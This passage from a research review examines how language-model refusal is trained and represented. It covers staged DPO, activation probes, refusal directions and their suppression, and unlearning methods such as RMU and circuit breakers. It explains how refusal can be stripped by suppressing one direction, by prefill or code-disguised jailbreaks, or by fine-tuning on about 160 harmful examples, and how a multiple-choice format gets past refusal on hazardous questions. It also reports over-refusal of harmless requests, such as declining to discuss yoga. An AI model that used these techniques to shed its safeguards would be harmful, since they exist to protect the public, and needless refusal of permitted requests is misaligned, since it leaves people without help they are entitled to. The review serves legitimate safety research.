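Between tokens 20 and 100, the mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. A suppression of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely. In this experiment, then, even standard DPO had a considerable effect well past the opening. This seems to conflict with the claim that DPO leaves late positions almost untouched, though the tokens here came from unsafe replies, which DPO trains the model to make less likely.

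The DPO formula suggests that stages help because replacing the reference with the current model resets the comparison to zero. This restores the training signal, which had weakened as the model came to prefer the refusal. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues saw the gap between safe and unsafe replies jump at the start of each new stage. On three sets of harmful requests unlike most of the training data, the average rate of harmful replies fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9% with staged training. Across five kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%.

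### Using the model's own recognition of harm

Zhang and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged. Chat software places a marker at the start of each assistant turn. During refusal training, the refusal comes right after this marker, so the researchers suspected that the activations there had come to encode whether a conversation was harmful. They inserted the marker again partway through replies and trained a linear probe on the resulting activations to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. The probe classified more than 99.5% of held-out conversations correctly across several model families. A probe on the activations of the last ordinary token was much less accurate.

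These models therefore still distinguished harmful text from harmless text deep into an answer, even when they kept writing the harmful text. Any-Depth Alignment checks the activations at intervals and stops the reply if the probe detects harm. It stopped nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, it wrongly stopped 0.4% of the replies to XSTest, the set of harmless requests that look harmful, and at most 1.8% on seven ordinary benchmarks. After the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on harmful data, the probe still detected about 90% of harmful answers. But the check is separate from the model, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch it off, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

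In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the model write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model for stating the right decision, as long as it also writes a reply, regardless of what the reply says. The researchers see shallowness as useful, because if a short stretch of text determines the rest of the reply, a developer can make sure that stretch contains a considered decision.

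Ma and colleagues tested this on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. The average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Removing the stated decision while keeping the assessment did more damage than any other change they tried. The models also refused considerably more harmless XSTest requests, though Ma and colleagues call the increase modest. The refusal rate on these requests doubled for Llama, from 10.0% to 20.4%, and more than tripled for Qwen, from 7.2% to 26.4%.

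The per-token KL divergence between the model before and after this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then fell, so the two versions make similar predictions again by the time they write the reply. ShallowDefend thus moves the decisive tokens later and gives the model more text to base them on, but the reply still largely follows from what came before it.

### Models that reason before they answer

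Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. In principle, this gives them hundreds or thousands of tokens to consider a request, so the first few need not determine the response. Studies of open reasoning models find that the early tokens still matter a great deal, though their findings differ on how much the later tokens contribute.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four models reason about the same prompts several times and generate several answers from each piece of reasoning. Answers that shared the same reasoning agreed on whether to refuse much more than answers that shared only the prompt, so the outcome was not always fixed before the reasoning began. On prompts where the reasoning made the difference, the opening sentence often determined the outcome for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate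 the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more pessimistic. They trained a linear probe on activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the probe correctly told which was which 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. After about 20% of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The reasoning sometimes swung between arguments for refusing and for complying, but about three quarters of these swings came when the outcome was already nearly certain. No model became better at both refusing harmful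 requests and answering harmless ones when reasoning was turned on.

The two studies are compatible. A probe can predict most outcomes because most requests are clear-cut, while the reasoning still decides the borderline cases that Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately selected. Ri and colleagues also found that when a swing affected the outcome, it nearly always did so in the direction of the argument. Their models have 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger models may deliberate more.

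Studies agree less about where refusal fails. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe for refusal and applied it throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed high during the reasoning, then fell sharply just before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead found a sharp drop at the first token of the reasoning. Both studies included the same imitation-trained Llama model, so the difference probably reflects how they measured refusal. The first used a probe on the last layer, while the second compared each model with a matching chat model across all layers. These models are also a poor test of refusal training because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note, there is no record of any specific safety training for them after they learned to reason.

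Training can also target the reasoning and the answer together. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model separate rewards for assessing a request in its reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and offering safe help. In tests on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, this made the models safer than rival methods did and led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. A stock refusal alone wouldn't earn all four rewards, so the training encourages changes beyond the opening words. However, safer replies don't by themselves show how deep the change goes.

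### Deep refusal with the knowledge intact

SAVeR² also aims to keep the model's other abilities. At each step it computes one gradient for safety, *g*ₛ, and one for tasks such as mathematics and coding, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

new *g*ₛ = *g*ₛ − ((*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ)/‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

With *g*ₛ = (1, −1) and *g*ᵣ = (0, 1), the dot product is −1 and the new safety gradient is (1, 0). To a first approximation, the safety part of the step then doesn't worsen performance on the other tasks. A developer can therefore aim for a deep change in how a model responds while deliberately protecting much of what it can do. The protected tasks don't include hazardous knowledge, but the safety rewards don't train the model to forget it either.

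Other methods show this more directly. Any-Depth Alignment can stop an answer after thousands of tokens without changing any of the model's parameters, so the model must still know everything it knew before. *First Token Matters* also froze its models and trained only one artificial token, a list of 4,096 numbers placed at the start of the reasoning. Removing the token restores the original model. On StrongREJECT, adding it cut the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 2.2%.

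Kumar and colleagues did change the parameters, and their staged DPO made unsafe replies far less likely at nearly every position. The effect seems too large to come from forgetting facts. If only one token in ten stated a fact, and training had suppressed only those tokens, each would need a suppression of 90 to produce an average of 9 across all tokens. It is much more likely that ordinary words became less probable too, because training had shifted the model toward a different kind of reply. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, stayed within about three points of those under standard DPO, but neither test would reveal a loss confined to hazardous facts.

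Per-token divergence alone can't show whether a model lacks knowledge or is only refusing to share it, because a model that never learned the material would also give low probabilities to the facts in a harmful answer. A better test is to measure the probabilities of the same facts in contexts that don't trigger refusal, such as a textbook passage or a multiple-choice question. If the probabilities recover there, the model still has the knowledge, however far into a harmful answer its refusal reaches.

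## How refusal is represented inside the model, and whether knowledge goes with it

When a model refuses to give an answer it knows, its activations must differ from when it gives the answer. In many open models, much of this difference lies along a single direction. Researchers can suppress that direction, see whether the refusals stop, and then test how much the model still knows.

### A difference between two averages

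Like other concept directions, the *refusal direction* is a difference between two averages, both from the same layer and token position:

*r* = average *h* over harmful requests − average *h* over harmless requests

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose activations average (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference between these averages is *r* = (3, 4), which has length 5. The dot product of an activation with *r*, divided by 5, measures how far the activation points along *r*. It is 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless one. Along (4, −3), which is at right angles to *r*, the value is 0.2 for both averages, because they differ only along *r*.

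Individual requests can still differ in directions at right angles to *r*. One with the activation (8, 2) also scores 6.4 along *r*, but it scores 5.2 along (4, −3). If the model stored information about viruses in that second score, suppressing *r* would not change it. An activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to *r*, so there is plenty of room for knowledge to survive. But the model may also use *r* for purposes other than refusal, and only an experiment can show what the model loses when *r* is suppressed.

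### Suppressing the direction in 13 models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports this experiment on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction suppressed, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Since suppressing the direction reduces refusals and adding it produces them, the direction is a cause of refusal.

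General test scores barely changed when the researchers suppressed the direction. The results below are for the largest model in each family, before and after suppression. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA asks questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
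| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which every model's score fell. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. The drop may reflect a change in how the models respond to such topics, though the scores can't rule out a small loss of knowledge.

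Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals with little loss of general capability. Arditi and colleagues showed that suppressing a single direction could do much the same without further training. However, their tests did not measure hazardous knowledge, and suppressing the direction did not always eliminate refusal. When the Llama 2 models received their developer's standard system prompt, a block of written instructions that includes safety guidelines, they gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of harmful requests, far fewer than without the prompt. These models could therefore still decline in some other way.

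It is also unclear what the direction represents. The model usually refuses the harmful requests but not the harmless ones, so comparing the averages of the two groups mixes harmfulness with refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent danger, or something with no simple description.

### Many directions, one control

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports *cones* of them in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone is built from a few basic directions, and any mixture of these with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The largest cones had five dimensions.

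Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds involved safety or content rules. The other five covered requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treated it as human, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, and harmless requests that the model refused by mistake.

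The 11 directions were clearly different. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. Yet amplifying almost any of them had the same effect. The researchers used 200 test prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. Strongly amplifying any one of the directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Amplification made the models refuse more without making them better at telling which requests to refuse.

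Two different directions can have the same effect if they share a component. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but their first component is the same. If that component triggers refusal, adding either vector will cause it. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of features. The different kinds of refusal shared a core of features, and each kind added features of its own that mostly affected the wording. For example, amplifying the direction for incomplete requests made a model express confusion, while amplifying the direction for requests beyond its abilities made it stress that the task was impossible.

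In these experiments, researchers could make a model say it was unable to do something by shifting its activations, without removing any of its knowledge. A model that says it can't do something may therefore still be able to do it.

Suppressing directions gave less uniform results. Removing the safety direction ended most safety-style refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the four kinds that involve the model's abilities, its supposed humanity, or missing information. But on a common pool of refused harmful requests, removing the direction for general safety refusals changed at most 14% of the refusals, while removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds changed 70% to 87%. These results are hard to reconcile. They suggest that the direction identified as the refusal direction depends a good deal on which requests are averaged to find it, but also that the different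 kinds of refusal share a large component.

### Recognising harm is separate from refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two differences that the averages mix. They used cases where a model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, because harmfulness and refusal don't occur together in those cases.

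Chat software adds a few tokens after a user's request, before the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At the end of the request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so those for a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model refused, and the activations for the same request resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. In Llama 2, a harm direction computed at the end of the request had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction.

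Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to the activations for a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore described a request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

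A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is a proper answer to the question, so a model that gives it hasn't refused. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may just make the model produce words that it uses for refusing. This explanation weakens the claim that the direction represents a decision to decline, but it supports the distinction between refusal and harm. The results for harmful requests are stronger evidence for that distinction, because the model normally answered "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction changed its answer to "No". If the direction had meant "this is harmful", adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

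The harm signal was also more durable than refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harm signal hardly changed. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. The researchers used the harm signal to build a detector, which correctly classified 75% of one type of disguised request to a Qwen2 model. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, correctly classified 17.8%.

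*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the distinction in a model with a different design, a multilingual mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The change in activations that accompanied refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. The harm signal was strongest at layer 9, while the refusal change grew in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Because the two are separate, the model could detect harm fairly evenly across languages and still refuse much less reliably in some.

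At least three things can vary independently in a model: whether it has the knowledge to answer a request, whether it represents the request as harmful, and whether it refuses. For example, a jailbroken model may have the knowledge, represent the request as harmful, and still answer.

### Training the two signals to move together

If jailbreaks exploit the gap between recognising harm and refusing, a developer could try to close it. In *HARC* (short for "harmfulness and refusal coupling"), Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed an intervention on the model's internal representations to do this. They first found that different jailbreaks suppress different signals before the reply starts. One left the harm signal intact and weakened the refusal signal, another did roughly the reverse, and a third that disguised requests as computer code weakened both. With the first two, both signals came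 back strongly while the model was writing the harmful answer, but too late to stop it.

For a harmful request, part of the training loss is

loss = max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_refusal)

where *p*_harm and *p*_refusal are the cosine similarities of the model's activations with the harm and refusal directions, and *m* is a target value. If *m* were 0.5, a request with a harm similarity of 0.6 and a refusal similarity of 0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training would strengthen only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss pushes both similarities down to zero or below. The same kind of loss applies to the activations while the model writes its reply. Further terms train it to write refusals to harmful requests and penalise changes in its answers to harmless ones. Nothing in the formula makes one signal depend on the other, but after training the two directions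 had become much more alike in the layers that the training targeted.

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless XSTest requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 69.9% |
| | imitation of refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 69.9% |
| | DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 70.0% |
| | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 76.4% |
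| | imitation of refusals | 25.7% | 33.9% | 76.0% |
| | DPO | 32.4% | 16.5% | 76.4% |
| | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 76.3% |

The comparison between HARC and imitation is the cleanest, because they used the same training texts, while DPO used others. HARC reduced jailbreak success rates further and also refused fewer harmless requests than the original models. It helped least against requests disguised as code, presumably because there was little harm signal to strengthen. The success rate of these requests on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. On Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the other three jailbreaks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

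HARC acts on a model's activations to tie refusal more closely to the recognition of harm. It doesn't aim to remove knowledge, and the MMLU scores show no sign that it did. Chua and colleagues report that someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples. They suspect that the narrowness that spares the model's other abilities also makes the training easier to reverse.

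### The same questions with and without answer options

These experiments measured general knowledge, if they measured knowledge at all. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked all 3,668 hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP in two ways. They used the original multiple-choice versions to test whether Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B knew the answers. They also made open-ended versions by removing the four options and rewording the questions where necessary, and asked Llama each of these ten times and Qwen eight times.

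Llama refused about 10% of the time when it had to answer in its own words, and Qwen about 1%. In the multiple-choice format, both almost always chose an option, even for questions they usually refused in open form. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused, and in several subject areas at least as often. There was no statistically significant correlation between how often a model refused a question and whether it chose the correct option. A refusal from these models is therefore a poor indicator of whether they know the answer.

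Epifantsev and colleagues then looked for the reason inside the models. They used a *tuned lens*, a small trained translator for each layer that turns its activations into probabilities for the next token. These roughly show what the model would write if its processing stopped at that layer. For open-ended questions that Llama tended to refuse, the probability of "I" rose gradually from around layer 11. "I" is a good marker of refusal because Llama began 99.5% of its refusals with it and only 1.7% of its other answers. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I" stayed near zero. In Qwen, the jump came between layers 22 and 25. The timing of the jump didn't depend on whether the model refused the open-ended version of the question.

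The activations fit this picture, at least in Llama. At layer 11, activations for the mostly refused questions had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open form, but only 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Ordinary harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and clearly harmful ones about 0.34. By this measure, the multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology were much like harmless prompts. Even the open versions were closer to harmless prompts than to harmful ones, which may be why Llama answered most of them. WMDP deliberately excludes the most sensitive material.

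Epifantsev and colleagues also measured WMDP performance again after suppressing the refusal direction. Llama became less likely to refuse the open-ended questions, but the probabilities of the correct letters were essentially unchanged. This result is the most direct evidence so far that suppressing refusal leaves hazardous knowledge in place, but it covers only one model with 8 billion parameters and only knowledge that a multiple-choice test can detect.

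Their causal explanation is weaker. They proposed that choosing a letter competes with refusing, and tested this by switching off the attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. With ten of these heads switched off, the probability of the correct letter in Llama fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten random heads in the same layers did almost nothing, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads, but it is small, and the model would still have refused very rarely.

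In Qwen, switching off the corresponding heads did not restore refusal. The similarities to the refusal direction were all near zero, and Qwen refused so few questions that one comparison used only 40 of them and another only 27. The behavioural finding therefore holds for both models, but the internal explanation holds mainly for Llama.

Much of the effect came from the instruction to reply with a single letter rather than from the answer options. Among questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability of the refusal word was still about 0.5 when the options were given without this instruction, and about 0.05 with it. Part of this drop is expected, since a model that replies with only a letter cannot write a refusal.

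### Why a WMDP score is not a safety score

A WMDP score measures knowledge, so a higher score means more potential for misuse. The score can be badly misleading as a measure of safety, though some evaluators treat a lower score as a sign that a model is safer. If a developer trains a model to refuse every open-ended question about weapons but the model loses none of its knowledge, its WMDP score won't change, and the training will appear to have had no effect. A very weak model that tries to answer every dangerous question will score about 25%, which makes it look very safe.

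The findings support how researchers use WMDP in unlearning work. If refusal training lowered the score, a drop after unlearning might only mean that the model had become more reluctant to answer. But in these two models the multiple-choice format bypassed refusal almost entirely, so reluctance is unlikely to explain a large drop, though disruption still could.

Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones. Some developers go further and measure refusal and capability on different versions of a model. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse, to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. This version remained well below the capability needed, and the fully trained model continued to refuse. Testing only the fully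 trained model would not have shown whether it could run such a campaign if it did not refuse.

### From cheap removal to separate capability

People often move from the observation that refusal is cheap to remove to the conclusion that it is separate from capability. Written out, the argument needs several premises:

1. A small intervention makes a model stop refusing.
2. A model that has stopped refusing can use everything it knows.
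3. If its scores on general tests stay the same, so does its dangerous capability.
4. Other models, including larger and newer ones, behave like the ones that researchers tested.

There is good evidence that small interventions can remove refusal from many open models. Arditi and colleagues found that this worked on all 13 models they tested. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and more recent open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove, and that average capability scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, a modest loss at worst.

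A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give good answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests and usually found them much less effective than earlier papers had reported. Most earlier automated graders had given high marks to models that were willing to answer but had nothing useful to say. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss as a fraction of the model's original accuracy:

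tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without refusal training

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly before a jailbreak and 60% after, it has lost a quarter of its original accuracy, a jailbreak tax of 25%. The model may still have all its knowledge, since an elaborate prompt can distract it without erasing anything. Suppressing a refusal direction doesn't change the prompt, which may be why Arditi and colleagues saw so little damage. So the premise that a model can use all its knowledge once it stops refusing is roughly right for some methods and wrong for others.

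It is less certain that results on general tests carry over to dangerous capability. The unchanged WMDP probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B are some evidence that they do, but they concern single questions. Serious misuse would probably take many steps, and small losses at each step would compound. If an intervention lowered a model's chance of completing each step from 99% to 98%, the change would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but the model's chance of completing 50 steps in a row would fall from about 61% to 36%. A model could therefore score almost the same on general tests and still be considerably worse at long tasks, although none of these studies observed such a loss.

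The least supported inference is that these findings apply to the most capable current models. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to proprietary or future models, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. The more detailed studies of refusal's structure mostly used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, though Chua and colleagues also applied HARC to two models with 70 and 72 billion. Larger models might spread refusal over more directions or entangle it with abilities that smaller models lack.

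In at least one reasoning model, refusal depends partly on text the model has already written. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This model normally refused all 100 harmful test requests. Weakening the refusal direction reversed only 39% of these refusals when the model kept its original written reasoning, but 94% when it wrote new reasoning with the direction weakened. This makes refusal harder to remove by changing only the activations of the final answer, but it doesn't tie refusal to knowledge, and the researchers did not measure whether the new answers were correct.

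Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that a model can lose its refusals and keep its knowledge, not that it can lose its hazardous knowledge and keep the rest. The refusal direction is easy to find because models respond to very different dangerous requests in much the same way. Knowledge of virology consists of many separate facts, with no common response to average over. A direction may indicate that a text is about viruses, and some models that have undergone unlearning have a direction that hides what they know, but suppressing either direction would not delete the facts.

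## Methods that degrade a model's internal features

To make even a jailbroken model of little use for dangerous tasks, a developer has to interfere with its knowledge as well as its refusals. Representation-level methods try to do this by training the model until its activations on hazardous text no longer support a useful answer. The best known is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test.

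### The two losses in RMU

RMU needs a forget set and a retain set. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues built the forget set from scientific papers that the WMDP questions were based on. For cybersecurity, they filtered a large collection of documents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They did not train on the questions because they wanted a method that could suppress knowledge of a whole field after training on samples of it. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with a retain set very unlike the forget set, since closely related texts could reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

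Before training, the researcher makes a frozen copy of the model and chooses one layer. The researcher also draws a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and scales it to length 1. This vector, *u*, stays the same throughout training. The forget loss is

forget loss = average of ‖*h*_new − *c*·*u*‖² over the tokens of the forget set

where *h*_new is the chosen layer's activation in the model under training and *c* is a fixed number that makes the target unusually long. The retain loss compares the model with its frozen copy:

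retain loss = average of ‖*h*_new − *h*_old‖² over the tokens of the retain set

Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets how strongly to protect everything else.

The target direction in RMU is random and has no meaning. An early version of the method instead pushed activations away from "expert" and towards "novice". Li and colleagues think the target's length matters more than its direction, because later layers have trouble processing very large activations from an earlier one. They found that adjusting only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough.

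### One update in two dimensions

Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. For a token from a hazardous paper, the input is *a* = (1, 0) and the output activation is (2, −1). Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 10, so the target is (6, 8). The forget loss is (2 − 6)² + (−1 − 8)² = 97. The retain loss is zero because the model is still identical to its copy.

The gradient of the forget loss with respect to the activation is 2 × (2 − 6, −1 − 8) = (−8, −18). A training step of size 0.1 changes *W* so that the activation moves by (0.8, 1.8) to (2.8, 0.8), and the loss falls to about 62.

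The same matrix also processes harmless text. If a token from Wikipedia has the input *b* = (0.5, 1), its activation moves by (0.4, 0.9), half as much, because the dot product *a*·*b* is 0.5. The retain loss is now 0.97, so the next step moves *W* partway back.

Training can satisfy both losses by using a direction that distinguishes the two inputs, such as *n* = (1, −0.5), for which *n*·*a* = 1 and *n*·*b* = 0. Suppose the layer learns to add the vector (4, 9) multiplied by the dot product of *n* with its input. The hazardous activation then lands exactly on the target, and the harmless one doesn't move. But a token from an ordinary virology textbook might produce the input (0.9, 0.2), and the layer would add 80% of the same vector to it, so training could also damage knowledge closely related to the hazard.

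The solution in this example consists of a detector, *n*, and a fixed vector that the layer adds when the detector responds. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and are not simple matrices, but refusal training produced a similar arrangement in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

### RMU's results

Li and colleagues reported these scores in 2024, before and after RMU. MT-Bench rates a model's conversation on a scale up to 10.

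| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

These results were impressive for the time. The older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr either left much more of the hazardous knowledge than RMU did or did far more damage to the rest of the model's knowledge. Linear probes on the RMU models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks got the original Yi-34B to answer correctly in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This test used only one question from each field.

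Other researchers have not always done as well with RMU. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B. The biology score fell only from 71.2% to 49.4%, while MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. They were comparing RMU with their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors would have, but a developer with a new model would face the same tuning problem.

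Li and colleagues wrote that, because training changes only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built on RMU but changed both the loss and the target. Their method compares the activation in the new model with the activation that the original model would have computed for the same token:

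rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of *h*_new and *h*_old)

If the original activation is (3, 4), an unchanged model has a loss of 1. Moving the activation to (4, 3) lowers the loss only to 0.96. At (4, −3), which is at right angles to the original, the loss is zero and no longer changes the activation. Any other activation at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the original also has zero loss, whereas RMU pulls every hazardous activation towards one point. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss on their own data, it failed to converge.

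A retain loss like RMU's keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Its weight starts at zero and gradually rises to match that of the rerouting loss, so training first emphasizes disrupting activations on harmful text and then increasingly emphasizes preserving those on harmless text.

RMU's forget set represents a body of knowledge, and much of it consists of scientific papers. Circuit breakers instead target harmful output, and their training set contains replies that a chatbot shouldn't give, across several categories of harm. For models that already refuse, Zou and colleagues often removed the user's request and kept only the harmful reply, so that training would target how the model writes the reply, not how it refuses. The retain set included ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals.

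A model with circuit breakers could, in principle, still answer every WMDP question, because picking a multiple-choice option is not a harmful reply. RMU could leave a model able to write threatening messages, since that doesn't require knowledge of virology. A developer worried about weapons knowledge might therefore reasonably choose RMU, while one worried about abusive chatbots might choose circuit breakers.

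Zou and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests, both plain and combined with nine kinds of attack. Adding circuit breakers cut the average compliance rate from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. Some of the largest drops were for attacks that start the harmful answer on the model's behalf, which exploit how shallow refusal training is. Llama's compliance with these fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Llama's MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00, but it refused 6.2% of a sample of real users' requests, up from 2.2%.

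The protection also depended on which kinds of harm the training examples covered. When Zou and colleagues trained on a single category, the model's robustness on the others depended largely on how similar they were to it. A developer still has to anticipate what kinds of harmful output a model might produce, but not the attacks that might elicit them.

### ELM and NPO, which score outputs

Not every method that aims to remove knowledge acts on activations. Gandikota and colleagues developed ELM, or erasure of language memory, which uses the model's own idea of how a novice would write. They run the original model on hazardous text three times: plainly, after an introduction attributing the text to an expert, and after one attributing it to a novice. From the three sets of probabilities they compute a target for each next token *v*:

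target(*v*) ∝ *p*(*v*) · (*p*(*v* | novice)/*p*(*v* | expert))^η

The exponent η controls the strength of the change. Suppose only two words could come next, one of them a technical term. The model gives the term a probability of 0.6 by default, 0.8 as an expert and 0.2 as a novice. With η = 1, the term gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the other word gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. After rescaling, the term's target probability is about 0.09. Training then adjusts the model to match these targets on the forget set and its original probabilities on the retain set.

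ELM is an output-level method by this definition, even though Gandikota and colleagues confine its changes to small add-on matrices in the early layers, where earlier research had located factual knowledge. It did well on larger models, lowering Llama-3-70B's score on WMDP biology from 82.4% to 32.1% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 82.7% to 32.7%. Qwen2.5-32B lost only two points on MMLU. Zephyr also produced much more fluent text about the erased topics after ELM than after RMU.

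The target gives some reason for doubt because it comes from a model that has all the knowledge and is adjusting its predictions to suit a novice. A model could match the target by losing the knowledge or by learning to imitate a novice permanently.

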